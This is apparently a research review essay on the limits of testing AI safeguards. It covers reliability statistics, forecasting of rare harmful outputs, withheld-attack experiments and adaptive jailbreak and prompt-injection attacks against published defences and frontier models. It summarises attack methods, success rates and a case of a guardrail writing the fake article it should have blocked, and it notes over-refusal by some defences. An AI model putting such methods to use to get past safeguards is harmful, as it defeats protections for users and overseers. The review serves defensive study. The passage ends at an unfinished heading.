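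Suppose the program fails at an unknown rate of λ times an hour, and that before the test the engineers consider every value of λ equally plausible. A program with rate λ gets through t₀ hours of testing with probability e^(−λt₀), so a clean test makes low rates more plausible than high ones in that proportion. To find the chance that the program survives another t hours, the engineers average over all the possible rates, giving each its new weight:

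P(survives t more hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a one-in-eleven chance of running for another 10,000. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first need a billion failure-free hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years.

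Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting assumption is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. But if engineers start out more confident, most of their final confidence comes from that earlier belief. In one example, engineers test a program for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. They can conclude this only if they gave it about a 46% chance before the test.

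A good track record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded on all of n projects, and the engineers started with no idea how good it was, the expected chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, ten generations of well-behaved AI models would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh misbehaves. The formula also assumes that all the generations are equally hard to get right, and Littlewood and Strigini consider that kind of assumption optimistic.

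Developers usually repair the failures they find, but the gains from repair shrink over time. In test data Littlewood and Strigini give for a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often appear first, and the remaining ones take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who fixes one failure in 1,000 tests can't simply count the other 999 as passes for the repaired version.

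Also in 1993, NASA Langley engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to directly test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. They also examined how failure rates fall as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

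Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. AI developers face the same problem when they put a filter in front of a model trained to refuse. If each layer misses one attack in 1,000, the pair may miss far more than one in a million, especially if an attacker is searching for an input that beats both.

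Butler and Finelli say the required testing is possible in one case, when a system handles few inputs in normal use and engineers can test it much faster than that. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Developers can also test AI safeguards quickly, so running 110 million tests of a filter would be expensive but feasible, but choosing tests that represent future attacks is much harder.

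### Attackers do not draw at random

Both calculations assume that tests and later encounters come from the same pool. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the assumption matters even without an adversary, since the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Ordinary chatbot users behave somewhat like a stable pool, because their requests next week will mostly resemble this week's, but an attacker can choose requests unlike those in the tests.

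Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a filter. A developer who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 99.9% chance of seeing none get through, and can correctly conclude that random prompts rarely succeed. But a determined attacker could find in an afternoon a fault that ordinary users would trigger once in 5,000 years. An attacker who finds the working prompt will send it repeatedly and may tell others, so the success rate per attempt climbs from one in a million towards 100%, although the filter hasn't changed.

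A safeguard's failure rate depends on who is sending the prompts as well as on the safeguard. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models, and adds that automated red teaming can show how a model fails but not how often, because it shifts the tests towards prompts that cause failures. A developer can get a meaningful failure rate from random tests of mostly harmless traffic, or realistic attacks from a red team, but has no simple way to get both from the same tests.

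A clean record against a red team is some evidence that a safeguard works, but counting every attack as a separate test overstates that evidence. If 1,000 attacks are all variations on 50 ideas, the record is closer to 50 tests. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on how often new ideas would work is then 6%, not 0.3%. Even that bound assumes that the next attacker's ideas come from the same pool as the red team's.

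Hiring a red team much better than any likely attacker may not make up for this. That approach often works in other kinds of engineering, because a structure that holds a very heavy load will hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it carries over to software, which fails on particular unusual combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. A highly skilled red team can miss an attack that a less skilled person finds by trying something strange. Its failure to break in is good evidence about the kinds of attack it tried and weaker evidence about other kinds.

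### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

Developers who can't list the attacks they have missed can still try to estimate how common they are. The method comes from the codebreakers of the Second World War. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good needed to estimate the probability of events they had never seen while they worked on the German navy's Enigma machine. Their estimate is

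chance that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

The share of observations on a list whose type appears only once is a good guess at how often the next observation will be of a new type. This is because if any observation on the list had come last, its type would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else on the list.

Suppose a developer has logged 200 successful attacks, sorted them by type, and found 12 types that occur only once. The chance that the next successful attack is of an unseen type is then about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate is rough because there are so few observations. *NOVA* (2026) gives the standard margin of error for *n* observations as on the order of 1/√*n*, which here is about seven percentage points. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the attacks, since merging similar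 types leaves fewer that occur only once.

Software testers use the estimate in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each route through a program's code as a species to be discovered. In its main example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image library and found no crashes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 routes had occurred exactly once, and the chance was below one in a million. An undiscovered crash would count as a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes such a crash. Stopping when this limit is low enough is much better than waiting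 for a long gap between discoveries, because the length of the gaps can change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

Böhme says that his estimates cover only inputs that this particular fuzzer can generate. Another fuzzer, or a person, might find a crash in an hour. Even for a single fuzzer, the forecasts can be wrong when the fuzzer learns from its discoveries. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute. The fuzzer reached 83.3%, because it had started to build on inputs that reached new parts of the code.

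*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias. A fuzzer that learns becomes more likely to hit a given error as the run goes on, so its early record understates the later risk. The paper develops estimators to correct for it. But researchers can study a fuzzer's rules, and nobody has a comparable description of all the people who might attack an AI model.

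Attackers who repeat what works also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose one of the known attacks spreads online and adds 1,800 successes to the developer's log. The 12 rare types now account for 12 of 2,000 successes, and the estimate falls from 6% to 0.6%, though the developer has learned nothing about unseen attacks. The log can also miss the most dangerous types, because someone with a valuable attack may save it for an important target.

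Repair also changes what the 6% means. If the developer blocks every type of attack seen so far, the next successful attack is certain to be of a new type. The original 6% then estimates how much of the attackers' earlier success would remain if they kept choosing attacks as before. For a product the developer can repair, removing 94% of successful attacks is a good result. But attackers whose favourite methods have stopped working will probably look for new ones, and the developer can't use the estimate to predict how quickly they will find them.

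### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still show how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability, for each query in a small test. They then used these measurements to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries.

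The researchers take the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). When they plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is, the points usually lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release. Along the line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor.

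For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about −1.8 at 100,000 queries, so the worst of those should produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably not reveal this danger.

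Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write the requests and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, the forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error for many purposes, but a developer who learns that the risk is nearer 1% than one in a million can act before release.

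The method works only if the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The ten highest scores show how quickly risk rises among the rarer queries in one pool, and another pool may have a different slope or a few queries far above any fitted line. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study such shifts, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. They hope that past use will often represent future use, which is reasonable for ordinary customers. They also tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, while popular models handle billions of queries.

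Later work found that the forecast can fail even when the pool stays the same. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest risk among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

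Schwarzer and Niekum attribute some of these errors to rare kinds of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, so it will measure only how the model handles other prompts. Ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100. A new type of attack is also missing from the test, but the attacker can send it as often as they like.

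Their remedy is to train the model so that its risk follows the line. The training splits a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalises the model when its results on the test set poorly forecast its risk in the deployment. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold without raising the worst-case risk. But the model can learn only from rare inputs in the collection, so the method is unlikely to help with an attack that isn't there.

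Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the individual probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model would take. They changed the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from this altered version, and corrected mathematically for the change. The method requires access to the model's weights.

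Their results also show how little one refusal proves. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely words, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. They also had another model rephrase the requests without trying to break the safeguards. For one request, this raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Someone with no special skill who only rephrases a question may therefore face a much weaker safeguard than the one the developer measured.

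Angell and colleagues used the measured risks of some rephrased requests to predict the highest risk among others. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers had split the rephrasings at random, so both groups contained versions of largely the same requests. The experiment tested predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to make than predictions about a new type of attack.

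Eshra and colleagues build the pool from scratch, using a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts, so that anyone can reproduce the pool and every prompt has a definite probability. To reach rare failures, they keep the prompts that come closest to failing, generate more like them, and repeat, tracking what share passes each stage. If a tenth passes each of three stages, the final group makes up one-thousandth of the pool. With as few as 200 prompts, they could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long answers, a costly fault they found in all twelve models they tested. The estimates differed greatly between pools, and the researchers say these estimates are suitable for comparing models under controlled conditions but do not show how often a fault will occur in real use.

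Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could keep updating a forecast after release and watch for queries that come closer to causing harm. This would help if attackers improved gradually, because the developer could fix the safeguard before anyone succeeded. But an attack that works the first time anyone sends it would give no such warning.

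## Experiments that withhold the attack until the defence is fixed

A withheld-attack test checks how a safeguard copes with unfamiliar attacks. The builders finish the safeguard, then try it on attacks they have not seen, much as antivirus testers freeze a program's list of known viruses and test the program on newer ones. How closely this resembles a real first encounter depends on what the researchers withhold.

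The weakest version of this experiment withholds only individual examples. Researchers shuffle a collection of attacks, train on most of it and test on the rest, so every type of attack in the test also appears in training. A harder version withholds whole types of attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tried both on one detector. Its accuracy was 100% when the researchers withheld a random tenth of the data, but 75.5% when they withheld three types of attack. They had built the prompts from shared templates, so the random test repeated wordings from the training data.

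Researchers can also withhold a whole data collection at a time, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does with 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Eleven of the collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector could score well just by recognising where a prompt came from. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which random splits inflated a standard accuracy measure by several points compared with withholding whole collections.

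The version of this experiment most like real use withholds all data from after a certain date. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by taking 76 templates from one website, sampled by popularity, and combining them with different harmful requests. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the popular tricks changed in 2023, among attackers who were not trying to beat this detector.

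### How the test leaks into the training

A withheld-attack test is worth little if the defence's training data already includes the attacks. This can easily happen because developers train on public data and most test collections are public. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured the problem in fifteen prompt-injection detectors, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard scored highest on BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, where it caught 95.1% of attacks. It caught 2.1% on AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent using tools such as email and banking. PIGuard's published training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA.

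None of the attacks behind the 95.1% score was among them. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu used only the test half. But both halves came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. Some of the surrounding text was identical, since PIGuard's training data contained exact copies of 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. A search for only the test attacks would have missed these copies.

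Training on the text of an attack did not help PIGuard detect it in a new setting. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, as short prompts. When Liu hid all 62 in the product names of a simulated online shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both AgentDojo and the shop test, catching 82.2% and 100%. Liu found no overlap between its training data and either test, but it had trained on documents and tool outputs with instructions hidden in them. On BIPIA's emails and tables it caught only 37.7%. An attack can therefore be new in its wording, its type or its setting, and a test that withholds one of these may leave the others familiar. Outsiders can rarely check what was familiar to a detector, because only two of the fifteen came with enough published training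 data to audit.

### What training against one attack does for others

Image-recognition researchers faced this problem earlier. Slight changes to a picture can make a program mistake a dog for something else, and the usual defence is to train the program on pictures altered this way. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack. They reserved six kinds, including artificial snow, fog and warping, for testing defences built against the two most commonly studied attacks. A model scores 100 on their scale if it does about as well against an attack as the best model trained on that attack.

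An undefended model averaged 14.0 on the six reserved attacks. Training against an attack that limits the total change to the picture raised this to 50.7, so defending against one attack helped against quite different ones. When the researchers instead trained against the most commonly studied attack, which limits the change to each pixel, strengthening that attack raised the average on the reserved attacks to 42.3 but then lowered it to 31.8. Over the same stretch, the score on the attack used in training climbed from 72.1 to 88.1, so testing only on that attack would have hidden the decline.

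Training against both common attacks at once took twice the computing power of the better single-attack defence and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and no attacks, raised one model's average from 13.2 to 23.2.

In a 2023 rewrite of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the set to nineteen attacks, used eight of them for the main test and barred defenders from training on those eight. They also gave a definition:

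unforeseen robustness = average, over types of attack, of the model's accuracy when the attacker does their worst with that type

This definition assumes the type of attack is random, but a real attacker can choose it. One large model, ConvNeXt-V2, averaged 19.2% across the eight attacks but scored 0% against the one that exploits image compression, so an attacker who tried that type first would beat it every time.

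### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied a similar test to guardrail models, which label a prompt as safe or unsafe before a chatbot answers it. Young ran ten public guardrails, from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others, on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 were public and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, labelling 85.3% of the prompts correctly. It was correct on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones.

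Young created the 145 new prompts for the study, of which a guardrail should block 135 and allow ten. About half present a harmful request as academic research or company business. The margin of error on so few prompts is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain a 57-point drop. But Young acknowledges that the prompts may favour styles of attack that were expected to work, so 33.8% is a poor estimate of how Qwen3Guard would do against the next real attacker.

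The two sets also differ in how many prompts are harmless, about 38% of the public ones against 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score worse on the new set even if novelty makes no difference. That explains most or all of the drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young's totals imply that it blocked 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard's drop remains after accounting for the difference in mix, since it blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. These figures are approximate because the study's list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than its stated total. Young's statement that all the models got substantially worse on unseen prompts is therefore too strong, but the result for the best model holds.

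Qwen3Guard may have done so much worse on the new prompts because it had trained on the public ones, but Young says the data cannot prove this. The new prompts are also harder. Public prompts tend to be open requests for something like malware, while the new ones hide the purpose behind a plausible job or story. Some of the new prompts are barely harmful, such as a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. Letting these through may be sensible. The labellers agreed closely, but that shows only that they shared a standard. Young could separate the explanations by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still blocked about 90% of them, training on the public prompts would not be the main cause.

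*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) avoids the problem of disputed labels by testing the same 100 plainly unsafe requests with and without disguises. Its researchers disguised each request in three ways. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of the plain versions and far fewer of the disguised ones. Since the requests were the same, the disguises must have caused the drop.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and ranks them by how little their scores drop on new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks first, with a drop from 56.2% to 49.7%, but random guessing would rank higher because it would score about 50% on both sets. The score on the new prompts is a better guide, provided the test includes plenty of harmless prompts, because a guardrail that blocked everything would score 93% on Young's new set.

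Two of the guardrails also sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it, a failure that a count of right and wrong labels would not reveal. This happened in 13.6% of responses from one and 11.1% from the other. In one case, the guardrail wrote the fake news article it should have blocked.

### What the first victim still suffers

Peng and colleagues assumed that some new attacks will get through. Their filter, retrained on only one real example of each strategy plus imitations of it, cut the success of familiar strategies by 99.6% and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. Much of that reduction came from the imitations. Across the two test sets together, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter was retrained on the single examples alone, compared with 1.3% when a thousand imitations of each were added. Automatically written text-matching rules also did well against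 familiar strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on variants than the retrained filter did.

These percentages cover only attacks that arrive after the repair. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer only after sending it, for example because checking every answer first would be too slow. The first person to use each strategy therefore gets the harmful answer, as does anyone who copies it before the new filter is running. The researchers also warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks around it.

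Piet and colleagues later tested whether a detector could stay up to date by labelling the latest prompts each week and retraining on its own labels. With the false alarm rate set at one in 1,000 harmless prompts, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for a detector frozen after the first month. It did as well as a detector retrained on human labels. But the method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If a detector labels a wholly new attack as harmless, retraining on that label will reinforce the mistake.

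For such attacks, the researchers built a second system that checks the chatbot's answers. When an answer seems harmful, the system extracts the suspected jailbreak from the prompt and tries it with ten other harmful questions. If the jailbreak produces several different kinds of harmful answer, the system flags it. This method missed more jailbreaks overall, 4.1% at a false alarm rate of 1%, but it found some machine-generated attacks that looked nothing like the training data. It too needs a harmful answer before it can work, and the researchers expect it to catch a new jailbreak soon after its first use rather than during that use.

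### Defences that did generalise

Some recent defences have done well on types of attack missing from their training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that selects and rescales a few of a language model's internal components. Trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks. Adding human-written and machine-generated jailbreaks to the training raised this only to 96.6%. The defence seems to have learned to recognise harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguises them, which would be a good reason to expect it to handle new disguises. It also wrongly refused about 10% of the prompts in a test for excessive caution.

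*SecureCAI* (2026) reports on an AI assistant for cybersecurity staff. Attacks from categories left out of its training succeeded 7.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for a model trained with standard Constitutional AI, which teaches a model to follow written principles. The researchers credit their use of principles, but the comparison model learned from principles too, so the advantage must come from their choice of principles or from another part of the training.

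The highest score comes from a narrow task, detecting attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) took four families of attack, left out each in turn and trained a detector on the other three. On average the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which probably makes a new one easier to recognise. The test also covered only four families. If future families came from the same pool, four successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detector that misses up to 53% of them (since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Testing more prompts from the same four families would not reduce that figure.

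*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) concerns prompt injections that stay inactive until a trigger appears. The researchers split the building blocks of these attacks into two groups and checked that no text overlapped between them. They then trained a detector on attacks made from one group and tested it on attacks made from the other. When the attacks were hidden in real emails, the detector caught 88.0% of them and raised false alarms on 4.7% of harmless emails. It scored almost perfectly on attacks without the emails, but the researchers warn against treating that score as a prediction of real-world performance. The test withheld the wording of every part of the attack but kept its overall structure, so the results are good evidence about new versions of a known type of attack.

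Developers can also build a defence without any examples of attacks. The filter in *Trust The Typical* (2026) learns what safe prompts look like and flags anything unusual, so every attack is new to it. When set to catch 95% of attacks on one standard set of harmful requests, it also flagged 15.8% of safe prompts, about a quarter as many as the best rival. That is a large improvement, but few companies would accept a filter that flags about one in six safe prompts. The filter also performed poorly on subtler attacks, as one would expect, since it can't detect an attack that looks like a typical prompt.

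How well a defence generalises may depend on how much new attacks borrow from old ones. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) found that its defence worked well against unseen combinations of techniques from some known jailbreaks, but less well against combinations from others. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks recombine old tricks. They extracted 16,901 descriptions of tricks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, and reduced those from before 15 August 2024 to about 400 basic tricks. They could describe each trick from later attacks using an average of five to seven basic ones. Models trained on combinations of the basic tricks resisted the later attacks better than models with other defences.

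This is encouraging for developers, because 400 tricks are few enough to train on. But the later attacks cover only about three months, and they come from researchers who build on each other's papers. An attacker working in secret may borrow less from earlier work. Describing a new attack in terms of old tricks can also leave out the detail that makes it work.

### What withheld attacks leave out

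In most of these experiments, the people who built the defence already knew about the withheld attacks, which were new only to the model. They chose which types to leave out, had often read the papers describing them, and could adjust the method until the score on those types looked good. A stricter test would have a separate group keep the attacks secret and allow only one attempt, since the builders would learn something about the attacks from each further attempt. Even this test could only include attacks that somebody had already thought of. A good result would be useful evidence that the defence can handle attacks its builders missed, but weaker evidence that it can handle attacks nobody has thought of yet.

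The attacks are also static, so the tests don't cover attackers who revise failed attempts. Liu therefore treats every detection rate in that study as an upper bound, including the best detector's 82.2% and 100%.

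## Experiments in which the attacker studies the defence

Withheld-attack tests leave out attackers who study a defence before trying to beat it. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people know a cipher's design, which is hard to replace after a leak, but the key is short and easy to change. Security engineers still assume that the attacker knows the design, and they call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

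The principle is especially useful for safeguards that must work the first time. Their builders can't predict what a new attacker will know, so it is safer to assume the attacker knows the whole design. AI safeguards also often have nothing like a cryptographic key, so once attackers understand how a filter works, the developer can't make it safe again by changing a few digits.

*PIPETTE* (2026) points out that researchers call attacks "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning, the word usually means that the attacker knows the defence. In computer security, it usually means that the attacker improves the attack through repeated attempts. The difference matters for a first encounter because an attacker who knows the design may succeed at once, while one who learns by trial and error leaves a record of failed attempts.

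### Defences for image recognition

Attackers who want a program to misread a picture usually calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the program's answer, then use the results to find changes that cause a mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine new defences whose inventors said they would hold against an attacker with full access to the program. Seven made the calculation useless, for example by adding randomness. This stopped the standard attack, but it only made the pictures that fooled the program harder to find. By approximating the missing calculation, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences trained the program on attacked pictures, and the resulting programs still got 47% and 15% of such pictures right.

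Two years later, most inventors of defences were running adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the recent defences they studied. Nearly all had been through such a test, yet most turned out to add no protection. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. Inventors often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The thirteen were not a random sample, but among them, passing the inventor's own adaptive test gave almost no indication of whether a defence would withstand someone else's attack.

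Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this work, because each defence needed an attack designed by hand. But *Claudini* (2026) has since reported that AI agents, working without human help and with full access to language models' internals, devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Developers can therefore no longer rely on a shortage of experts who can design attacks.

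### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95% for both Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text.

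Each automated attacker worked in a loop, proposing an attack, scoring the result and revising. One was a language model that read the methods section of the paper describing the defence and was trained with rewards for attacks that worked. It got 32 sessions of five tries at each target. Another could make up to 800 queries per scenario. When facing a detector, it saw the verdict and also the confidence score, which a real product would usually hide. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took.

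The same researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. Contestants could see how the AI agent responded, but nobody told them that a defence might be present. They adapted only by trial and error, yet still found attacks that worked in every scenario.

Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. An automated search without knowledge of this design succeeded in 76% of scenarios on one model. When the attacker had MELON's paper and code, the rate rose to 95%. Repeated trying accounted for most of the attacker's success, but knowledge of the design cut the share of scenarios in which the attack failed from 24% to 5%.

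The model behind the defence mattered as well. These are some of the results of the automated search, which counts a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries works:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: scenarios broken | Median queries to first success | GPT-5 Mini: scenarios broken | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
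| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

A standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the model safe. Spotlighting, a defence based on prompting, cut the share of broken scenarios on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues' claim that such defences add no robustness is too strong for that model. They believe a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested. PIGuard was relatively strong, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

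The researchers left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks. The study therefore provides strong evidence about defences meant to recognise or resist hostile text, but little evidence about designs that limit what hostile text can do.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

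Companies put far more safety work into their leading models than researchers put into most published defences. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's leading models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 (which Anthropic later recalled and then returned to service) and its successor, Fable 5.1. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks, starting from 7,826 harmful requests. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

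| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of those combined attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fixed disguises, such as putting the request into a code, almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. In a tree search, the attacker tries several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and builds on the rest. Franco counts a whole search as one attempt, so some of its advantage over fixed disguises comes from having more tries. But an attack can do better than fixed disguises without adapting to the target's replies. A persuasive rewrite is a single prompt with no feedback, and it still worked more than ten times as often.

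Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, which may be why Fable 5.1, the newest, looks the weakest in the combined figures. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally with both methods, but from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 the success of persuasion rose about eighteenfold and the success of tree search less than doubled. This argument is weak, because a newer language model might have improved mainly at persuasion. Attacking Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done that.

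The models also differed in how often they answered. Among answered prompts, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from answering less often. For persuasion the differences remained, with success rates of 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. Not answering prevents harm, so the rates over all prompts are the right measure of how much harmful material gets out. The rates over answered prompts are harder to interpret because each model answered a different set.

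Fable 5 did best however many judges Franco required to agree. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, but better when at least three had to agree. The judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, so the study may have missed some successful attacks. It also tested the models without the filters and monitoring of a finished product, and these would lower the success rates in real use.

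The weak spots also differed between models. Opus 4.8 complied with some cybersecurity requests that the Fable models almost always resisted, while Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Even if the new attacker model explains part of this, a developer shouldn't assume that test results for one version still hold for the next.

### New opponents at Go

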